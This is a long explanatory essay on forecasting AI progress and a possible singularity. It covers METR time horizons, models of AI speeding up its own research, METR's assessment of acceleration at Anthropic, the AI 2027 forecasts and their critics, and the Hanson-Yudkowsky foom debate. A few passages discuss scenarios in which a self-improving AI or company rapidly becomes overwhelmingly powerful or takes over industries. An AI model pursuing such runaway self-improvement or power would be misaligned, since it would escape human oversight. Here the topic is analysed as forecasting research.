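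probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When the task length t equals the horizon h, the probability of success is one half. With b = 1, a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a system does not have a 50% chance on every task at its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

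In March 2025 the best system had a time horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had been doubling every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a longer doubling time of 4.2 months, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable.

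If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in October 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach a working year in mid-2030.

### How reliable the trend is

Long tasks are scarce because METR has to pay people to do them. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of these took people eight hours or more. Estimates for the best systems therefore became very rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks and added harder tasks for the November update.

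The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including cases where people tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does.

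Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and thirty minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond that point difficulty rises steadily with each doubling in length. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. All the growth since March 2025 in the length of tasks AI can complete has come in the harder range, which makes it more impressive.

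It is less clear whether the growth is super-exponential. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. The doubling time has since halved, but a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would explain that as well as continuous acceleration would. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January data, forecast slower progress from 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and gets rewards for success. They could do this while it used only a small share of their computing power, but eventually it can grow no faster than their total computing power. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

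### What an infinite time horizon would mean

If the horizon went to infinity at a finite date, that would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but Ord argues that it would not imply unlimited intelligence. In the formula above, as h grows without limit, the probability of success approaches 1 for a task of any length. The system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's collection, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples, learning on the job or having original ideas. An infinite 50% horizon does not even require perfect reliability, because a system that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would also have one.

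Ord adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed. An infinite horizon wouldn't by itself shorten the generation time of AI research, which has to approach zero for a true singularity in capability. Other systems could also still solve much harder problems than a system with an infinite horizon, using much less computing power.

Ord's point about chess ratings applies to any measure of AI capability, so whether growth is super-exponential can depend on the scale. But switching to a logarithmic scale can't create or remove a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm would reach infinity on the same date.

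The kind of task matters at least as much as the scale. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, AI systems have time horizons around 20 times longer than METR's estimates, while on typical tasks inside AI companies their horizons are two or three times shorter. Companies can train AI on checkable work by rewarding correct answers automatically. METR's November tests also included work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

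### When better software speeds up its own improvement

A time-horizon trend can be extended without knowing what drives it. To predict an acceleration, forecasters need a mechanism, and many use one that Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and his colleagues have analysed. They begin with Jones's law for ideas and suppose that AI can do research as well as people. The research labour L is then computing power C multiplied by A, the efficiency of AI software:

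L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C held constant, this implies that growth accelerates only if λ, the benefit of extra labour, is larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

In Jones's model, steady growth in labour sustains growth in technology at λ/β times that rate. If λ/β is 1.2, labour growing by 10% a year sustains efficiency gains of 12% a year. But more efficient AI amounts to more labour, so labour now grows by 12%, which sustains gains of 14.4%, and so on. If λ/β is 0.8, the same steps give gains of 8% and then 6.4%, and the process dies down.

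A ratio just above 1 produces a fairly slow explosion. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 15 times the length of the first doubling. With β at 0.2 instead, each doubling takes 24% less time, and efficiency becomes infinite after about four times the length of the first.

In a 2025 paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that the ratio was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This range is so wide, and its median so close to 1, that the equation can't show whether there would be an explosion. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. In 2026 Davidson built a simple model in which superintelligence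 arrives within about a year if the loop accelerates.

Ord regards the equation as roughly a lower bound, because it covers only efficiency and AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. This is reasonable only if the equation includes everything that could slow the research down.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Suppose labour, L, and computing power for experiments, E, matter equally, so that research effort is √(LE). If E is fixed, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 41%. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ/2 − β, and the loop accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 2. A ratio of 1.2, measured while labour and computing power were growing together, would then be too low for the loop to accelerate.

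One reply is that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that compute fell as fast as efficiency rose, the same chips could run more and more experiments, and the original condition would hold again. This reply may hold for small experiments. It is weaker if researchers can trust a result only after testing it on a model close in size to the largest, because companies keep making those models larger.

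In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. In one version of their model, it could do so easily. In another, which allowed for the growing size of leading models, it hardly could, so extra AI researchers would soon run short of experiments to learn from. The answer depends on which experiments matter, and the results don't establish which version is right.

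### METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

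Outsiders can't check most of the case for these figures. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis too.

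The public scores fit more than one account of how progress changed. Scores for unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though scores for released models alone allow this. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. Ord's point about scales applies here too, since "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index is worth the same at the top of the scale as lower down.

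If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
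2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the speed-up needed is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

The range of 2.5 to 3 in the first step corresponds to software supplying between two-thirds and half of earlier progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average coding speed-up of 4 times. A METR study published that February had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing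 to take part.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used an experiment instead of self-reports. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave each person eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot on one well-defined task. Because it compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

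### From *AI 2027* to a quarterly forecast

The AI Futures Project has tried longest to turn such evidence into dates. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. The authors based the scenario on extrapolated trends, expert feedback and about 25 role-playing exercises. They later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

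The statistical model behind the scenario allowed time horizons to grow super-exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. The blogger titotal criticised this assumption because it leads to an infinite horizon within a few years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that modelling is better than intuition alone, and says the authors never expected readers to trust the model completely. That is a fair defence of building a model, but it doesn't justify assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time.

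The group replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The new model used time horizons to estimate how capable AI must be to automate coding, and then simulated how automation would speed up research.

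The forecasts then moved earlier again. The table gives median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

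Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him and not because of any measurement. With a doubling time of four months, lowering this requirement alone moves the date about six months earlier.

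By August the group considered the time horizon a poor guide, since nobody knows what value, if any, corresponds to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI already made coding twice as fast and that an automated coder would make it 20 times as fast. He also assumed that the speed multiplier minus 1 doubled every five months. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The update used company revenue as a third method, and all three gave similar dates.

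The authors remained very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### How the 2025 predictions did

The scenario made many numerical predictions, so its authors could compare it with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65% of the forecast pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

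The results varied widely between measures. The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace the authors had meant to forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

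At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. This is a good record so far for a forecast that many people considered wild, but it mostly tests the ordinary trends in the scenario, because the scenario's intelligence explosion was still to come. The speed-up of research, which matters most for the explosion, was behind schedule in early 2026.

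### The November 2026 update

After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put progress five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

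They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The table shows what each method implies for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report, exponentially | mid-2028 |
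| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising amount of speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if the software loop accelerates | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match an acceleration of only 1.2 times in May 2026. Most of the other methods extend a trend without further feedback from automation, so their dates could be too late. Self-reports that exaggerate the speed-up would make those dates too early.

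The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Several methods use figures from Anthropic, so an error in how the company or METR measured progress would affect them all. The research-taste method also takes settings from the AI Futures Model, so the two aren't independent.

The February date is also weak because it relies on a small and unusual minority of runs from a model that had just made a bad prediction. In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave a probability of less than 4% to an acceleration of 1.7 times or more by November, and the February date comes from keeping only the runs that match.

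The authors acknowledge the miss and consider whether wrong settings or faults in the model's design explain it, but they describe their analysis as highly preliminary and reach no firm conclusion. They do infer that each additional point of capability must recently have added more speed-up than earlier points did. A year earlier, they had moved their dates later partly because they expected less speed-up at this stage, so that revision, meant to correct the first model, probably contributed to the miss. The miss is much smaller if the true acceleration is near 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range.

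Even some people who expect very rapid progress think the new dates are stated too confidently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The sceptics' case

Other critics argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those implied by *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long.

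A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts, by about 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. A widening gap would be a far more serious problem, and Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. But four months is a short period, and Redwood Research's much smaller gap of two or three times suggests that the result depends on how researchers choose and grade the tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a shortfall when testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

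In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, each of which has its own delays. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that AI often has to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve.

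This is a strong argument against sudden change throughout the economy, much like the weak-links argument. It is weaker against an acceleration inside AI companies, which can adopt their own tools immediately without waiting for hospitals or regulators to change. To argue against that acceleration, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to point to limits on research itself, such as the need for experiments and judgement.

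The two camps disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, and that AI with such abilities would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed mainly about whether it would arrive soon.

Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks in METR's November tests and told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised the models fell short on them. These tasks matter for the 2027 forecasts because a superhuman AI researcher would need to choose good research directions as well as write code. Time horizons on checkable work could keep doubling on schedule without AI learning to choose those directions well.

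## Extrapolation and causal argument as evidence

Forecasts of automated AI research combine a measured trend, such as the growth of time horizons, with a feedback loop that should make the trend steeper. Most other accounts rely mainly on one or the other. The table compares the nine accounts as methods.

| Account | Quantity tracked | Shape of curve | Mechanism | Date | What would refute it | Treatment of novelty |
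|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 population equation | world population | hyperbola | larger coalitions cope better with nature | November 2026 | population leaving the curve, as it did | absorbed by the trend |
| Economic history | population or world output | hyperbola (Kremer, Roodman) or series of exponentials (Hanson) | more people have more ideas; for Hanson, rare great inventions | 2047 (Roodman's median); about 2067–2075 (Hanson) | growth that stays steady or slows all century | absorbed by the trend; for Hanson, a jump to a new pace |
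| Kurzweil | computing power per dollar | double exponential | better tools speed up work on the next ones and attract money | 2029 and 2045 | doubling times that stop shrinking, as they seem to have done | absorbed by the trend |
| Milestones | pace of major events | hyperbola or logistic | none agreed | 2004 to 2058; for Modis, a peak around the internet or AI | missing milestones, judged by rules set in advance | the measured quantity |
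| Cosmological end states | complexity, density or computation | none fitted to data | energy from a collapsing universe (Tipler); pressure towards efficiency (Smart) | far future or none | endless cosmic expansion (Tipler); civilisations that keep spreading (Smart) | absorbed, as steps towards a fixed end |
| McKenna's timewave | "novelty", without a unit | fractal | the pull of a final event | 21 December 2012 | only the end date, which passed | the supposedly measured quantity |
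| Intelligence explosion | machine intelligence or research speed | exponential or faster, up to a ceiling | machines design better machines | none needed; Vinge gave 2005–2030 | better AI that doesn't speed up AI research | a jump to a new pace; for Vinge, a limit on prediction |
| Economists' models | output and technology | steady, accelerating or hyperbolic | machines replace labour in production and research | none from the models alone; Nordhaus gave 2100 or later | almost complete automation without faster growth | a jump to a new pace once few bottlenecks remain |
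| Measured AI progress | time horizons, benchmark scores, research speed-up | exponential or faster | AI speeds up AI research | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | no acceleration as AI takes over research | absorbed at first, then a jump to a new pace |

None of these mechanisms gives a date by itself. Solomonoff, for example, based the starting pace of his feedback loop on how fast computing prices had fallen.

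### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about these methods on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought machine intelligence would matter enormously and probably arrive within a century. They disagreed most about "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

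Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself and eventually takes over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team invented the mouse and demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which a single team can't supply, and he asked why a self-improving AI would be different.

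Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He divided forecasting problems into three kinds. If you understand every part precisely, as with a moon rocket, you can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before. If the problem resembles many earlier ones, as with a construction project that may run late, you should expect the usual result and distrust arguments that this time is different. But if the underlying causes have changed, the past cases no longer apply, and you can only reason about the new causes and accept a rough conclusion.

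Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law. He had no objection to extending it from 2008 to 2015, because human engineers would still be doing the work. But if minds a million times faster replaced the engineers, he was confident that progress would speed up, though he couldn't say by how much or along what curve. He also pointed to the first molecule that copied itself. Nothing in the previous nine billion years resembled natural selection, so no one could have predicted it from a trend. He admitted that he might not have foreseen birds and squirrels either, so the example is better evidence of the limits of extrapolation than of the power of causal reasoning.

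Hanson replied that every forecast uses abstractions, which keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. You need a hammer's length and weight to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to judge it as wall decoration. Economists had tested their abstractions about innovation on many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own. In the post "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argued that people should test such ideas on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. He repeated the advice in *Vet Abstractions*, calling the lack of such testing his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

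Yudkowsky asked where Hanson's categories came from. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from knowing what its poison does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method would work for a creature nobody had poisoned before. Putting farming, industry and self-improving AI into one class assumes that they work alike. In a later remark quoted in *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky called such arguments "reference class tennis", because everyone can choose a different class.

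Hanson was right that untested ideas deserve less confidence, and he applied this to his own forecast, putting the chance that his series of growth modes would not continue at between a quarter and a half. But economists had tested their models only on economies in which people did the research, so those tests couldn't show what happens when machines take over that work. Yudkowsky's argument strongly supports a speed-up but only weakly supports a particular size, since an economy that doubles every month, as in Hanson's next growth mode, would also count as a speed-up. A faster pace of thought also doesn't settle whether one project would get far ahead of all the others.

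Yudkowsky partly met Hanson's demand in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report reprinted in the same book. He argued that the central question is how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its present intelligence to improve its hardware or algorithms, which he called the return on "cognitive reinvestment". He looked for evidence in chess programs, Moore's law and human evolution. Brains grew several times larger within a few million years, which suggests that extra intelligence kept giving an advantage. He proposed that each side express its return curves as equations and state which ones conflict with the historical record. This would make the causal argument testable on past data, although the evolution of brains is only indirect evidence about minds that redesign themselves.

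He also cited the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that a pattern in past data may fail once policy changes the behaviour behind it. For example, unemployment was often low when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and companies come to expect it, and the effect fades.

Both men have since cited AI progress as support for their views. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a human champion. He saw it as evidence that a simple design at one company could advance very fast. Hanson replied that a single program for a narrow kind of problem was weak evidence about AI in general. Yudkowsky later added that the gains from sheer computing power had undercut Hanson's reasons for expecting AI to scale slowly, but granted that this was harder to foresee in 2008.

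*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions that Yudkowsky and Hanson made in passing about events before superintelligence. It finds that Hanson probably did a little better, though the result depends on how much weight each topic gets. Neither predicted well what kind of AI would come first. They considered hand-written programs and copies of human brains, and Hanson expected the copies first, but companies succeeded by training large neural networks. Yudkowsky also expected feedback either to stay almost flat or to explode, depending on whether it passed a threshold. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed fits neither pattern well, unless it is the beginning of an explosion.

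### Tests for a fitted curve

A curve can fit past data closely and still be useless for prediction. One test is to fit it to only the earlier data and see how well it predicts the rest. If the curve has a finite-time singularity, repeating the fit with different cut-off dates should give about the same singular date each time.

Steady exponential growth shows why this matters. A hyperbola A = C/(t\* − t) has a growth rate of 1/(t\* − t). If you match it to a quantity that is growing at a rate g today, the singular date is

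t\* = today + 1/g

If growth is 3% a year and a forecaster assumes that the growth rate will rise in proportion to the level, the singularity comes out 33 years away. A forecaster who made this calculation in 1960, 1990 and 2020, with growth at 3% each time, would get 1993, 2023 and 2053, although growth had never accelerated. Real fits use more than the latest growth rate, but a predicted date that keeps moving later is a sign of the same mistake of assuming acceleration that isn't happening.

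The curve should also fit the data better than its rivals, but a better fit isn't enough. Grace (2020), of AI Impacts, reports that the Royal Navy's largest warships grew along something close to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The hyperbola fitted better than straight lines or exponentials, which left several jumps of more than ten years' progress to explain. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the Great Eastern, a civilian ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. The ship lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

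Extra adjustable constants make any curve fit more closely, so a fair comparison has to penalise them. A common rule, by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, gives each curve the score

2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of constants and L is the probability that the best version of the curve assigns to the data. The lower score wins. Each extra constant must therefore make the data at least 2.7 times as probable, and five extra constants about 150 times. Hanson's growth modes use at least five more constants than a hyperbola, but their average error is only about a sixth as large. They would easily pass this test if the data points were independent. Since many of the ancient figures come from the same few guesses, the real margin is much smaller.

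No formula accounts for the choices a researcher makes before fitting a trend, such as where the data begin or which events count as milestones. The choice of variable matters most. If 20 independent trends have no real acceleration, but each has a 5% chance of seeming to accelerate by luck, the chance that at least one will is 64%. A forecaster who reports only that one will appear to have found real acceleration. Switching from population to technology after population growth slowed raises the same problem.

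METR's time horizon does fairly well by these standards, because it kept growing exponentially for AI systems released after METR published the measure, although the growth was faster and was measured partly on different tasks.

### Why finite data can't reveal a singularity

Ord shows that even perfect data on returns over a finite period can neither establish nor rule out a mathematical singularity, unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the form of the curve. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how fast capability would grow at levels far beyond anything observed.

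Suppose capability A took 0.999 time units to grow from 1 to 1,000, at a speed of A². If this rule holds, A becomes infinite 0.001 units later. If the speed is instead proportional to A from that point on, growth is exponential and A never becomes infinite. The data up to 1,000 are the same in both cases.

A slowing trend can also precede a singularity. If capability A grows at a speed of √A until it reaches 1,000, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the climb takes 61 time units. If a breakthrough then makes the speed proportional to A², capability becomes infinite about 32 units later.

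Ord still counts past returns as some evidence. Returns are increasing if a 1% gain in capability raises the speed of progress by more than 1%, and observing this should make an explosion seem more likely. He also recommends checking whether the returns are rising or falling, and how far developers can shorten each round of improvement (the generation time). The second check requires knowing how companies design, train and test their systems, which a growth curve doesn't show. Near the border between explosive and ordinary growth, tiny differences decide the outcome, but measurements of AI capability are rough.

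The result concerns only mathematical singularities. Finite data can still show that capability has risen a thousandfold.

### How often technological trends break

Forecasters who extend a trend need to know how often trends suddenly break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), later extended to 38 technological trends, measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a technology gains two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

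The researchers found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme technical example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice that of TNT. The first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times that of TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, clear jump, and such jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

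These figures exaggerate how often trends break, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. They started from about ninety suggestions, many from members of the public (AI Impacts, 2019). Even in this selection, a trend had a large, clear jump only about once in a thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one during a twenty-year forecast is about 2%. The chance in modern times is probably higher, since most of the jumps came after 1800.

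Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a sudden jump of even ten years' worth of progress. This is mild evidence against sudden leaps in AI, but two narrow skills are a very small sample, and the image data covered only a few years.

Grace noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in growth rate. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump shouldn't assume that the old growth rate will return.

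Some jumps in a record would have been predictable from trends in the underlying technology. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but they couldn't affect the record until one could fly the whole distance. A forecaster who understood this threshold might have predicted the jump from trends in aircraft speed and range, but not from ocean crossings alone. Similarly, a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must be extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so had to break the speed record by a wide margin.

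### Past predictions of AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The dates often differed by fifty years or more. Predictors most often expected AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after they wrote, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date that always stays about twenty years ahead isn't tracking progress, and the date given by a hyperbola fitted to steady growth has the same problem.

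Of 55 predictions for which the predictor's lifespan could be estimated, only 12 put the arrival of AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. This gives no support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a spreadsheet column the pair had read as "is an expert" recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority, so some people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

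Armstrong then compared predictions from four groups. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The data were sparse, and the most optimistic researchers may have chosen the field because they expected early success.

Published predictions are also a poor sample of opinion. The database counts Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists as a single prediction, although it covered dozens of people, most of whom didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts adds that a wide spread of dates means many individual forecasts must be wrong, but that the distribution could still be informative.

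The study gives good reason to distrust dates based on intuition. It is weaker evidence against forecasts that use measurements of current systems, which hardly existed in 2012. A history of early predictions also doesn't mean that AI is still far away. A prediction in 2010 of "15 to 25 years" meant 2025 to 2035, which looks reasonable in late 2026.

Armstrong and Sotala also proposed testing curves that lack a mechanism by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, in some way the model ignores, and asking whether the curve would still hold. Moore's law did well because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's growth modes did worse. If the Industrial Revolution depended on Protestantism, and Protestantism depended on the accident of Martin Luther's life, then the timing of the industrial mode was also an accident. A defender of Hanson's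 model would have to deny one of these claims. The test exposes assumptions that a good fit can hide, though it doesn't show which history is right.

They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money from progress that needs a new insight. People can forecast the first kind fairly well, as video game makers do when they announce release dates. The second kind is much harder to forecast. In 2012, for example, nobody could sensibly have said when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Trends in computing therefore give a date for AI only if no essential insight is missing, an assumption many forecasters made without argument.

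### Forecasts that have come due

Several singular dates have passed without a singularity. Panov's milestones and Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola gave 2004, McKenna's timewave gave 2012, Modis's exponential gave 2022 or 2023, and the population equation gave November 2026. These failures count against the curves themselves, because the dates followed directly from the equations. Someone can still reinterpret a singular date as a sign of a coming slowdown, but the reinterpretation deserves credit only if they made it before the slowdown appeared.

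A missed date, such as I. J. Good's, weakens a causal argument less than a trend extrapolation, so the causal argument is harder to refute. Its defenders should therefore say what they expect to see before a singularity, such as AI research speeding up as AI does more of it.

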